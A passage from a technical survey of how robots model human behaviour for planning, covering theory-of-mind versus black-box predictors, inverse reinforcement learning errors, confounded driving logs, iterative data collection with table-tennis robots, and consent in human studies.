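The last factor is non-zero only for features that involve both cars, here only closeness. In the example, $db/dg = -w/(1+w)$, so with $w = 1$ the driver yields half a metre for every metre the robot takes. As long as the closeness weight isn't zero, the model predicts yielding even without any examples of it in the data.

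However, solitary driving provides no evidence about the closeness weight, so the theory-of-mind model's early success came from what its designers built in. The weight happened to settle at a non-zero value. Swamy and colleagues concede that, with a different starting point and no influence in the later data, the model would have looked just like the failing black boxes.

The zero gradient is not a property of neural networks in general, either. *Leveraging Neural Network Gradients within Trajectory Optimization for Proactive Human-Robot Interactions* (2020) describes a planner that uses the gradients of a learned pedestrian model to guide a robot through simulated crowds of up to ten people. The robot interacted with pedestrians, for example by waiting for one to pass before moving.

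### The merge experiment

The human driver in these experiments was a program. It maximised a reward with the same five features over a horizon of five steps, and it knew the robot's plan, so it matched the theory-of-mind model's assumptions exactly. Swamy and colleagues compared five methods:

- *Theory of mind* fits $\theta$ to off-policy data, in which the robot car drives at constant velocity near the driver.
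- The *off-policy black box* fits the network to the same data.
- The *on-policy black box* alternates between retraining the network and collecting new data with the resulting planner.
- The *idealised black box* also gets data from a robot car that plans with the simulated driver's true response function.
- The *model-free* method has no human model and learns by trial and error which robot actions earn reward.

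The theory-of-mind robot merged ahead of the driver even with only the solitary driving data. It improved with off-policy data and earned the highest reward of the five. The off-policy and on-policy black boxes let the driver go by at first and never learned to do otherwise.

The off-policy data explain the first failure. A car at constant velocity influences its neighbour only mildly, and the network could not extrapolate from this to the strong influence a merge requires.

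The on-policy failure is more surprising because collecting new data is the standard remedy for covariate shift. The remedy failed here because the robot started out waiting, so the new data also contained no examples of people yielding, and the model kept underestimating the value of merging.

The idealised data broke this cycle by showing the network how the driver responds to a robot that merges. Swamy and colleagues report that this black box reached the reward of the theory-of-mind model with about ten times as much data. However, they write in the caption to their sample trajectories that on average it still let the driver pass before merging, so it is unclear how reliably it learned the manoeuvre. Mixing idealised and on-policy data worked better than using idealised data alone.

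The model-free method needed several orders of magnitude more data and still earned less reward. Its task was harder because it had to learn how cars move, while the other methods were given the equations of motion.

### When the assumptions about the driver are wrong

A theory of mind should do well when it is correct. To see what happens when it is wrong, Swamy and colleagues altered the simulated driver in eight ways and retrained the models on each. The table also gives results from the January 2019 version, which tested seven of the drivers on a different task.

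| Altered driver | Difference from the assumed driver | Better model with ample data, January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in blind spots | Theory of mind |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away if the robot car angles slightly towards the lane | Theory of mind |
| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five | Black box |
| Nonisotropic distance | Minds closeness more in some directions than in others | Black box |
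| Bounded controls | Can accelerate and turn only half as hard | Theory of mind |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in the blind spot | Theory of mind |
| Panicking | Drives slowly, and stops if a car is less than two lengths behind | Black box |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the robot car | Not tested |

In the later merge experiment, the theory-of-mind model did better at first with every altered driver. The black-box model caught up in most cases but never overtook it, even though its data came, where possible, from a robot that planned with the altered driver's true responses.

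With the aggressive driver, the theory-of-mind robot got more reward than the black-box robot because its model made a wrong prediction. The model predicted that the driver would slow down a good deal, so the robot merged ahead. Merging in front of this driver was a bad idea over the five steps the planner considered, but it increased the robot's reward over the whole run.

Suppose merging incurs a closeness penalty of 3 at the start and earns 1 in progress every five steps, for 25 steps. If the robot plans five steps ahead with an accurate model, it calculates a reward of 1 − 3 = −2 and waits. With a model that expects the driver to make room, it might predict a penalty of only 0.5, calculate a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and merge. Merging is the better decision despite the wrong prediction, because the actual reward over 25 steps is 5 − 3 = 2.

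Two errors that cancel are a poor basis for a design. If engineers later improve the human model without changing the horizon, the robot may perform worse. With a different reward, the same false prediction could cause a crash. The result does show that engineers can't choose a human model by prediction accuracy alone, because a model's value depends on the planner that uses it.

Swamy and colleagues also took models trained on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones without retraining. Theory of mind generally transferred better. The myopic, panicking and bounded-controls drivers were slower than the original, so merges planned with theory of mind succeeded even more easily, while the black-box model made poor predictions from the unfamiliar inputs. Both models performed as well as before with the lane-prediction and blind-spot-protective drivers, because these drivers behaved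 much like the original.

### Why the two versions disagree

The abstract of the January 2019 version concludes that black boxes "eventually dominate" when enough interaction data is available. In the paper's results, they did so with three of the seven altered drivers. The on-policy black box began outperforming theory of mind after about 500 samples with the myopic driver and 900 with the nonisotropic one. With the panicking driver, the black-box robot learned to change lanes and pass at full speed, while the theory-of-mind robot barely skirted the stopped car.

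Theory of mind's four wins are less informative than they look. Three of the alterations made almost no difference to the driver's behavior because the robot approached from behind in the driver's own lane, where it was hardly ever in a blind spot and had no lane change to signal.

The change of task probably explains most of the disagreement. In the January 2019 task, the robot's reward weighted forward progress ten times as heavily as the driver's did, so even a robot with a bad model pressed up against the car in front and recorded how the driver reacted. On-policy data therefore worked, and with the unaltered driver the black box almost matched theory of mind, though it needed about a hundred times as much data. In the merge, a robot with a bad model waits and records nothing useful. Theory of mind's errors also happened to help the robot in the merge.

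Swamy and colleagues still expect black-box models to perform better on average, given enough data from the right situations. The merge results also come from five training runs per data size, compared with 30 in the January 2019 version. Neither version involved real people.

### How errors about people distort the inferred goals

Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume how people turn goals into actions. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred goals can be wrong, and so can every prediction that depends on them. Hong and colleagues asked how large this error can get.

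With continuous actions, for any set of recordings, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model in every situation, but whose inferred weights have a squared error above half the largest possible value. This worst case changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings, which no real bias would do.

Their positive result needs a smoothness condition. Roughly, as the weight on a goal increases, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

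$$\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is how the person really acts, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions, and $c$ is larger when the recordings distinguish more sharply between possible weights. Halving the model's error halves the bound.

The average in this bound covers only the situations that the recorded person visited, so the bound does not directly apply to predictions elsewhere. Hong and colleagues note that some new environments can amplify a small error in the weights into a large loss. Covariate shift is therefore still a problem even for a theory-of-mind model with nearly correct weights.

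Ordinary biases can cause serious errors in inferring what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without noticing a better one farther away. A model that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the farther one. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

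Engineers can make a similar mistake about a person's options. If a driver stays in lane because of a motorcycle that the robot's sensors missed, the model may infer that the driver dislikes changing lanes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in extreme cases such errors push the estimate towards the opposite of the person's true reward.

Keeping a probability distribution over $\theta$ instead of a single estimate does not solve this, because the distribution shows which candidate goal fits best, but not whether any of them fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, when the robot's list of features doesn't include height above the table. The paper's method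 addresses this by also inferring, during use, how well the model explains the person's behavior.

### Starting from competent behaviour and learning the deviations

People are rarely optimal, but they are usually much closer to optimal than to random. Several designs start from this assumption and use data to correct it.

In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) used a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. They first trained a network by having it play with copies of itself in many different kitchens, then used its weights as the starting point for a human model, which they fine-tuned on 20 recorded games. Because the network could already make soup before it was trained on any human data, it only had to learn from that data how people differ from an expert.

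Behaviour cloning on the same games without this head start produced a model that never delivered a soup in any of the five test kitchens. With the head start, the model scored much closer to the simulated human who had supplied the data. Robot partners trained with the improved models also did best in almost all the kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins.

The cloned models had nearly the same prediction loss, whether or not they could make soup. People in this game wait about 55% of the time, so a model can get a low loss mainly by giving waiting a high probability. Engineers who compared the models only by loss would have seen no reason to prefer one that could make soup. All of these results come from simulated humans.

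Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, deal with people who make the same mistake repeatedly. Their example is a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. The usual noisy-rational model treats each day's deviation as independent noise, so on day five it still predicts route B. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies, meaning complete rules for what to do in each situation:

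$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. Good policies are more likely in advance, and observation then shifts the probabilities towards the ones that fit this person.

Suppose 60% of commuters always take B, 10% always take A, and 30% have a 20% chance of taking A each day, regardless of what they did before. A randomly chosen commuter has a 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 16% chance of taking A on the first day. If the commuter takes A four days in a row, they can't be in the first group, and someone in the third group would do this only 0.16% of the time, so the probability that they take A on day five is over 99%.

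In Overcooked, this model predicted real players far better than noisy rationality did and about as well as behaviour cloning, which needs far more data from the same kitchen. It adapted to a player within a game of less than three minutes. However, engineers need to know the person's reward, and the person needs to be reasonably competent.

*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes an older design that sorts people into types. The method clusters recorded action sequences and learns a separate reward for each cluster, and the robot infers a new partner's type as they work together. In a test with 30 people, participants found this robot more responsive than one whose reward an expert had written by hand.

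### Modelling how the person models the robot

In Swamy and colleagues' model, the driver knows the robot's plan, whereas real drivers have to guess it from what the car does. A *second-order* model includes this guess, so the robot predicts the person by considering how the person predicts the robot. This makes planning circular, because the person's behaviour depends on a robot policy that the planner has not yet found.

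*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) avoids this circularity by temporarily assuming that the human also controls the robot and sees everything it sees. This gives an ordinary planning problem, whose solution assigns a value $Q(b, a)$ to each joint action $a$ given a belief $b$ about the state of the world. The human model then chooses joint actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(b,a)/T}$ and keeps only the human's part. A higher $T$ makes the modeled person more erratic. There is one such model for each goal the person might have, and the robot plans against the mixture of these models.

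One experiment tested this in a small grid world where a human and a robot had to meet at two broken devices and repair them together. Ten people played eight rounds with each of three robots. The robot that planned for a person who always picks one of the best actions ($T$ = 0) succeeded in 16% of rounds. The two robots that allowed for some mistakes succeeded in 81% ($T$ = 0.3) and 75% ($T$ = 0.5). Players often forgot to fetch a spare part and had to go back for it, and the $T$ = 0 robot got stuck because its model did not include that mistake.

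All three robots used second-order models, so the test with people shows the value of allowing for human error but not of second-order reasoning. The difference between 81% and 75% is about five rounds out of 80. In a world of 12 cells, computing the robot's policy took under two minutes for $T$ = 0, but the more tolerant models took 38 minutes ($T$ = 0.3) and 108 minutes ($T$ = 0.5).

Other second-order work concerns how people read a robot's intentions. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) gives the planner a function that translates its plans into the observer's perspective, for cases where the two observe different things. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) has the robot track the user's beliefs about its plan, but assumes that the user knows exactly how the robot makes decisions. This is weaker than assuming the user knows the plan itself,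 but it is still a strong assumption about a driver meeting a robot car for the first time.

### Language models as predictors of people

Classical theory-of-mind models need a list of possible goals and actions, and often a separate planning problem for each goal. Language models can suggest candidates and make rough predictions without a predefined list or separate planning problems. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to propose hypotheses and likely actions, and explicit Bayesian calculation for the inference. The combination helped smaller language models most.

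In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) ran a similar hybrid on a real robot arm. A person and the robot built a block structure together, each seeing only their own target view of it. For each view the person might have, a language model predicted the person's actions, compared them with what the person had done, and updated that view's probability.

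Five people tried the system. They needed 5.2 steps on average with the theory-of-mind component and 6.4 without it. The average was 10.2 with a robot trained by reinforcement learning, but four of the five gave up on that robot in frustration, so this isn't a completion time. The 1.2-step difference is encouraging but weak evidence that the theory-of-mind component helps, because there were only five people and two belief updates per task. In simulation, the reinforcement-learning policy succeeded in all ten runs with a partner trained alongside it and in none with a language-model partner, so it had probably learned habits that worked only with its training partner.

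A language model can also replace the human model entirely. Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, had OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drive simulated cars towards a merge point with no right of way, and compared their driving with recordings of pairs of people doing the same. Neither model had any training on the task. Both reproduced the human tendency for the car with the larger projected lead to go first. But when two cars have the same projected lead, people in the faster car are less likely to go first. Gemini showed the opposite effect, and o3 showed no clear effect.

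Pairs of human drivers collided in 2.8% of trials, pairs of Gemini drivers in 25.5% and pairs of o3 drivers in none. Excluding collisions, the average gap at the merge point was 3.85 metres for humans, 3.84 for Gemini and 9.28 for o3. A planner that relied on o3's predictions would therefore greatly overestimate the room drivers leave. A model can also match the human average gap, as Gemini did, and still be badly wrong about collisions, which matter most.

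The prompt also affected the results. When Mohammad and colleagues removed the model's previous plan from the prompt, o3 began to show the human response to relative speed, while Gemini lost two of the human patterns it had shown. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these failures may not persist, but a new model still needs the same comparison with human data. Speed is another obstacle. Mohammad and colleagues queried each model once per simulated second, whereas Schmerling and colleagues' planner needs hundreds of thousands of predictions in that time.

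### Criteria for choosing

None of these studies compares a black-box model with a theory-of-mind model while real people respond to the robot, so the criteria below are based mostly on simulations.

The amount of data matters most when it is very large or very small. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recommends imitation when data are abundant and the model will face similar situations, and inverse reinforcement learning when data are scarce or the situations are new. Even when Swamy and colleagues' black-box models worked, they needed ten to a hundred times as much data as theory of mind. For a robot that will meet each person only briefly, a prior towards competent behaviour is a sensible compromise.

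The coverage of the training data matters more than the amount, since the black box didn't learn to predict sharp merges no matter how many gentle ones it was trained on. Engineers can get some warning of this problem from existing recordings by training each model on the gentler interactions and testing it on the strongest. If the black box fails there and theory of mind doesn't, the assumed goals are helping the model generalize. If both fail, the robot needs new data before it attempts anything sharper.

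If the robot can do its job without influencing anyone, a simple forecast may be enough. The more a good plan depends on people making room for the robot, the more the model needs recordings of them doing so or a defensible reason to expect it. A robot can also switch models as it goes. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated robot car that switches between a model in which people carry on as before, one in which they act optimally but ignore the robot, and one in which they respond to it. The car moved to a model that needed more computation only when the likely gain justified it, and performed about as well as a car that always used the best model.

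If engineers know how people depart from rationality, they can build it into the theory of mind, for example by giving the modelled driver blind spots or a shorter horizon. They can also use prospect theory, a psychological account of how people overweight losses and rare disasters. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that prospect theory can represent cautious and aggressive drivers with a few interpretable parameters, but that these are hard to estimate from driving data and that existing models cover only single decisions. When people err consistently in ways that nobody can specify in advance, engineers can use a distribution over policies to infer the pattern from each person's behaviour. None of these methods describes a driver who panics and stops, so a black box trained on recordings of panicking drivers is the better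 choice for that case.

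## Collecting data on how people respond to the robot

The easiest data on human behaviour to collect are recordings of people interacting with one another, and many exist for driving. *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang et al., 2023) mentions one dataset that amounts to 18 years of continuous driving. But a driver chose to make every merge in a traffic log after looking at the other cars. A planner must predict what will happen when it chooses to merge, which can differ from what happened in the log even if the two merges look identical.

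### Why logged merges overstate yielding

Drivers often merge because they can already see the car in the next lane slowing down. Suppose the log and the robot's own encounters look like this:

| Driver in the next lane | Share of logged merges | Share of drivers the robot meets | Chance of yielding to a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already slowing | 80% | 30% | 95% |
| Holding speed | 20% | 70% | 30% |

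A model that predicts yielding from the merge alone learns that drivers yield 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 82% of the time. If the robot merges regardless of what the other driver is doing, drivers yield 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.3, or about 50% of the time. The log is accurate, and a larger one collected the same way would only make the 82% estimate more precise.

Statisticians call this *confounding*. Slowing is a common cause of the merge and of the yielding, so the two go together more often than the merge alone can explain. If $y$ is yielding, $m$ a merge and $z$ whether the driver was already slowing, the log gives

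$$P(y \mid m) = \sum_z P(y \mid m, z)\,P(z \mid m),$$

while the robot needs

$$P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(m)) = \sum_z P(y \mid m, z)\,P(z).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(m)$ means that someone imposes the merge, whatever the other driver is doing. The formulas differ only in how they weight the two kinds of driver.

If the model takes $z$ as an input, the problem disappears, and the robot no longer has to average over drivers. With the payoffs used earlier (10 for a successful merge, −100 for a crash and 2 for waiting), the expected payoff of merging is 4.5 in front of a slowing driver and −67 in front of one holding speed. A robot that relies on the 82% figure calculates −9.8 for every merge and always waits, so it misses the worthwhile merges in front of slowing drivers even though its model is too optimistic about the average driver.

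This remedy requires $z$ to include everything that influenced both the logged decision to merge and the response to it. Some of the logged drivers who merged in front of a car holding speed may have done so because that car's driver waved them in. If the log doesn't record the wave, even the 30% is too high. The log must also contain some merges of each kind, because no formula can recover responses that are missing from the data.

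### Treating the plan as an intervention

In the example, the driver slowed before the merge, so an engineer could add the slowing to the model's inputs. This is harder when the driver slows partway through the plan. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) proposes a network to answer queries of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Engineers train such networks on logs, using a recorded driver's entire future path in place of a robot's plan. But the recorded driver was reacting to other drivers throughout that path. If a car accelerates through a junction in the third second, a neighbouring car probably braked in the first, so the network can infer the earlier braking from the later acceleration.

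Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, showed that this can badly mislead a planner. They simulated two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human car is travelling at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s, so the human car would normally go first. The robot car plans to accelerate hard to 10 m/s. In the simulated traffic, cars rarely do that unless the other car is giving way, so a model conditioned on the plan predicts that the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot car carried out the plan regardless of what the human did, some simulated humans didn't yield, and those who did started braking much later than the model had predicted.

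Their remedy is to treat the plan as an intervention. The real driver can't see the robot's plan in advance, so the forecast for any moment should depend only on the part of the plan carried out by then. One way to ensure this is to feed the plan to the network step by step. Another is to train a joint model of all the cars and overwrite the robot car's motion as the simulation runs, as in the planner by Distelzweig and colleagues described earlier.

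Tang and colleagues also devised a test for the leak and applied it to Trajectron++, a network that forecasts the paths of road users. They split each six-second plan into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. The later parts shouldn't matter, but each contributed about a third as much as the first. When they blocked the connection responsible, the later parts' contributions fell to zero.

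The faulty version would have looked better on ordinary accuracy scores. Knowing the robot's future improved the network's likelihood score by 13.4% with the leak and 4.8% without it, although distance error improved by 6.9% in both cases. The robot's recorded future contains clues about the neighbour, so a model that exploits them scores better on logged data but performs worse when a robot uses it.

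A step-by-step model can still be confounded by a wave that no sensor recorded. Its predictions can also be wrong for plans unlike any in the log. Tang and colleagues recommend a separate check that flags such plans before the planner relies on them.

Factories and homes usually lack even a biased log, because each task is different and few robots have done it around people. Pandya and colleagues therefore wrote the robot's influence into the model by hand, for a person and a robot choosing among a few shared goals. If $\theta_R$ is the robot's goal, the person picks goal $\theta$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta s(\theta)}$, where

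$$s(\theta) = w_1\,\lVert x_H - \theta\rVert \;-\; w_2\,\lVert \theta - \theta_R\rVert \;+\; w_3\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{prior}}\rVert.$$

The modelled person prefers a goal that is near their position $x_H$, far from the robot's goal and close to the goal they already had in mind, $\theta_{\text{prior}}$. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are not based on data, so misleading logs cannot bias the model's account of the robot's influence. Justifying the weights still requires observing how people respond to the robot.

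### Retraining on the robot's own encounters

The standard way to collect those responses is a loop:

1. Deploy the current planner around people, within fixed safety limits.
2. Record each situation, the robot's plan, everything the planner used to choose it, and what the person did.
3. Add the new recordings to the existing data.
4. Refit the human model to the combined data.
5. Let the planner search again with the new model, and return to the first step.

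This method adapts DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, in which an expert corrects a copying robot's actions after each round. A model that predicts people needs no expert, because what the person did is the correct answer. The old data stay in the training set because each new planner tends to avoid situations where the last one failed. A model fitted only to the latest round would have little data from those situations, so its predictions there could become wrong again and lead to the same failures.

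The loop addresses mismatch because the data come from the situations the planner creates. It also helps with confounding, because engineers can log every input to a planner, whereas nobody can list everything a human driver noticed before merging. If the human model receives the same inputs as the planner, no cause of the robot's choice is hidden from the model.

Pooling the robot's data with the old log brings some of the bias back. If drivers yielded in 82% of 1,000 logged merges and 50% of 100 robot merges, the pooled rate is 79%. Engineers can give the robot's merges more weight, or they can learn how cars move from the log and how people respond to the robot from the robot's data alone.

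On-policy data collection can stall. Swamy and colleagues' on-policy learner kept waiting, so it never saw anyone yield. To collect the missing data, the robot must sometimes try an action that seems worse according to its model.

That can take many trials. With the payoffs above, the break-even rate of yielding is 92.7%. If the true rate is 95%, the robot needs about 360 merges to put that rate two standard errors above the threshold, and the driver won't yield in about 18 of them. Nobody should run the experiment if each of those 18 is a crash.

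Exploration around people therefore has to use actions the robot can back out of. The robot can signal or drift towards the lane marking, and see whether the driver makes room while there is still time to withdraw. This is weaker evidence than a full merge, because a driver who ignores a signal may still brake for a car that has crossed the line. But it extends the data beyond the actions already tried, so the next trial can go a little further.

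### Table tennis as a test of the loop

Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) ran a version of this loop with real people in *i-Sim2Real*. A robot arm played table tennis with five amateurs, and both sides tried to keep the rally going. The robot used a trained policy instead of a planner, but training in simulation, like planning, searches for behaviour that does well against the human model.

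Abeyruwan and colleagues modeled each player crudely, with 16 numbers giving the lowest and highest values of the ball's starting position, velocity and landing point on the robot's side. The simulator drew each value independently from its range. They fitted the first model to shots the player hit across the table while the robot did nothing. They trained a policy against this model in simulation, then continued training on the real robot with that player for about two hours. They added the player's new shots to the data, refitted the ranges and took the policy back to simulation. Each player went through three rounds.

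The first model was badly out of date as soon as the robot began to return the ball. Without a robot, the five players' fastest sideways ball speeds ranged from 0.68 to 1.70 m/s. The range rose to 2.30 to 3.40 m/s after one round of play and 2.68 to 3.45 m/s after two. By then the model had nearly settled for beginners, but intermediate players' shots were still changing.

Rallies with the finished robots averaged 22 hits, and the longest was 150. Abeyruwan and colleagues compared these robots with a one-pass baseline, which trained in simulation against only the first model and then spent the same total time with the player. Rallies with the iterated robot were about 70% longer for beginners and 175% longer for intermediate players.

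The one advanced player did much better with the baseline. The iterated robot hit fast shots with topspin, the player returned them faster still, and the robot knocked the ball off the end of the table. Spin wasn't among the 16 numbers, so the model couldn't have learned about it from any amount of data. This plausibly explains the result, though Abeyruwan and colleagues say they can't fully account for it. The average gain over all five players was only about 9%, which is within the noise. Four of the five also co-wrote the paper, and each player trained only one robot of each kind.

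Abeyruwan and colleagues also trained a robot from scratch against a late version of each player's model and gave it only 35% of the usual time with that player. For beginners and intermediates, it did about as well as the fully iterated robot, so the repeated rounds helped mainly by producing a better model of the player. In a small test with one person, a robot trained on a very wide range of balls set by hand did about 40% worse than one trained on the learned range, so broad coverage did not make up for the lack of a learned model.

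The robots also had to play people they hadn't trained with. The iterated robots kept about 70% of their performance, and the baselines kept about 30%.

D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, changed the human model for a robot that plays to win. Drawing each property of the ball from its own range produces balls that nobody hits, such as one that travels very fast towards the robot while climbing steeply. The new simulator draws the position, velocity and spin of a recorded ball together and perturbs them slightly, which keeps combinations that occur in real play. D'Ambrosio and colleagues report that this method transferred to the real table much better than the independent ranges had.

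"Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis" describes a dataset that began with 40 minutes of play between people and some throws from a ball machine. Over three months, the robot played seven rounds of rallies with more than 50 opponents, and the rally data grew from about 2,600 balls to 14,200. Performance was still improving when collection stopped. In matches against 29 new opponents, the robot won 13, including every match against beginners and none against the most advanced players. The physics simulation and the controllers had also changed, so the match results don't isolate the effect of the human model.

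The rounds filled gaps in the data unevenly. Rounds two to five added more than 3,300 balls but only 26 lobs, while round six added 551. Most of the fast balls came from the initial data and the first round, and D'Ambrosio and colleagues couldn't train a specialist for them, partly because they had too few examples. Data collected from many people can still lack the behaviour the robot most needs to see.

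Each simulated episode is a single shot, so neither system's simulated player reacts to where the robot has just hit the ball. The models adapt to changes in the robot's behaviour only from one round to the next. That may be enough for returning a ball, but it would not be enough for a merge, where the robot has to compare responses to several plans before choosing one.

### Training a model on its own rollouts

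Engineers can reduce compounding error without recording new encounters between people and the robot. They can train the model of human behavior on *rollouts*, the sequences it generates by running forward from its own predictions, so that it learns to recover from its mistakes.

Nobody knows what a real driver would have done in a situation the model generated. DAgger would ask an expert, but traffic simulation has no expert available, as Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) point out in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*. They use the recording to choose the training target instead. If the simulated car is slightly too far left, the target is the motion that brings it closest to where the real car went next.

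This works only while the rollout stays near the recording. If the real car turned left at a junction and the simulated one goes straight, training on the target would teach the model to swerve back across the junction, which no driver would do. Zhang and colleagues' method, Closest Among Top-K, prevents this. The model chooses among 2,048 half-second motions. At each step, the method takes the $K$ motions with the highest probability under the model and picks the one that ends closest to the recording. With $K = 1$ the car follows the model alone, and with $K = 2{,}048$ it follows the recording as closely as the available motions allow, which amounts to behaviour cloning. Zhang and colleagues used $K = 32$.

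They fine-tuned one traffic model in several ways and scored the resulting models on 880 recorded scenes. The realism score compares 32 simulated continuations of each scene with what happened, on measures such as speed, distance to other road users and position on the road.

| Fine-tuning | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 |
| More behaviour cloning | 0.7590 |
| Rollouts of the single likeliest motion | 0.6361 |
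| Rollouts sampled from the 5 likeliest motions | 0.6478 |
| Closest of the 5 likeliest | 0.7423 |
| Closest of the 32 likeliest | 0.7616 |

Unrestricted rollouts did serious damage, so the choice of situations matters more than whether the model trains on rollouts. The gain from the best setting, though it looks small, was enough for the fine-tuned model, with 7 million parameters, to beat a 102-million-parameter model from the same family on the public leaderboard run by Waymo, the robotaxi company.

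Later methods replace the recorded target with a reward. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, argue that steering back to the recorded path isn't always realistic, for example when a simulated car is in a dangerous situation the real one never faced. They let the model drive freely and reward each rollout by how much the realism score would fall without it. Their model scored 0.7867, against 0.7856 for Closest Among Top-K under the same 2025 scoring rules. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) alternates supervised training with reinforcement learning and reports a score of 0.7858. These differences are tiny, and Ahmadi and colleagues warn that the scores may be levelling off partly because the measure is inadequate.

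The method has a more basic limit for robot planning because the human model drives every car in these rollouts. Training therefore covers ordinary traffic and the model's own mistakes. A planner that cuts in sharply creates situations that these rollouts seldom reach, and the recordings contain no human response to use as a training target. As a result, a model can become very good at predicting human traffic and still be wrong about how people respond to the robot. This error appears only when a separate planner controls one of the cars.

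### Patterns missing from the data

Engineers who design the encounters themselves decide which patterns to include. HABIT is a dataset of 10,563 demonstrations (164 hours) in which a person works at a table with a two-armed robot that a second person controls remotely. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used it in *HABIT* to train robot policies that copy the remote operator. These policies have no separate model of the person, but gaps in the data affect them in a similar way.

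In one task, a person and a robot sort rubbish into the same bins. Song and colleagues trained a policy based on the robot model π0.5, using data from sessions with one person. In tests with one person, the robot drew back in all 43 conflicts they counted. They then tested the policy with two people who stood side by side and took turns, with some overlap. The robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once, which the training data didn't include.

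Two collisions is a small sample, and Song and colleagues don't report how often the robot succeeded when both people moved together, so the failure rate for that pattern is unknown. A policy can also fail on patterns that are in its training data. A second policy, based on the model GR00T N1.6 and trained on the same data, failed to draw back in about 5 of 47 conflicts with a single person.

Recording more sessions is a slow way to capture combinations of people's actions. If two people each independently reach across the table 10% of the time, they both reach at once only 1% of the time. If they take turns, they may never reach at the same time. Someone has to list the combinations that matter and ask people to act them out.

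Staged sessions can also remove hidden causes. HABIT's operators knew the steps of each task in advance, so the robot's operator could have reached for an object before the other person pointed to it. Song and colleagues therefore required each operator to act only on behaviour they had just seen, and banned any signal that the cameras didn't record. In early sessions, the person always pointed immediately after the instruction, and the resulting policy moved before any gesture. Song and colleagues then varied the delay at random, up to 30 seconds, which separated the gesture from the instruction. The new policy waited for gestures that came up to four minutes later.

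Under the safety rule, the operator pulled the arms back whenever a collision was close. The recordings therefore show how people behave around a robot that gives way, but contain little about what they would do if it kept going. A human model fitted to these recordings would have to extrapolate to predict how people respond to a robot that doesn't give way.

### Cost, safety and consent

Training and testing robots with real people takes a long time. For the table-tennis robots, it took roughly 20 hours per player, including about six hours of practice for the iterated robot alone. D'Ambrosio and colleagues judged that much practice impractical for more complex skills, so they did all their policy training in simulation and used real play only to collect ball data and find weaknesses. This makes sense for most robots, because an hour with a person is more useful as evidence about people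 than as practice for the robot.

Song and colleagues took careful precautions in their study. An emergency stop was always within reach, and participants had a safety briefing and rested for 15 minutes after every 45 minutes of work. Participants consented in writing to the public release of the video, which blurs their faces. If a participant withdraws, Song and colleagues remove the recordings from their own copies and future training, but they can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The participants were employees of the institution running the study. It promised in writing that refusing would not affect their jobs, but employees are still in a weaker position to refuse than strangers.

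A robot car can't get other drivers' consent before testing how they respond to a late merge on a public road. The defensible course is to try unusual manoeuvres first with volunteers in a driving simulator or on a closed track, and to keep experiments on the road within what considerate drivers already do. These restrictions limit what the robot can learn. People may also brake less urgently in a simulator, where a crash can't hurt them, so simulator data can't establish how people drive on real roads.

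### People who learn the robot

Pooling data from all rounds assumes that people respond in round ten as they did in round one. Suppose drivers yield to the robot car 80% of the time in the first round, and the rate falls steadily to 60% by the tenth as they learn that it always backs off. A model fitted to all ten rounds with equal weight predicts 70%, but the rate in the next round will be about 58%. Giving recent rounds more weight reduces this error but leaves fewer data for rare manoeuvres.

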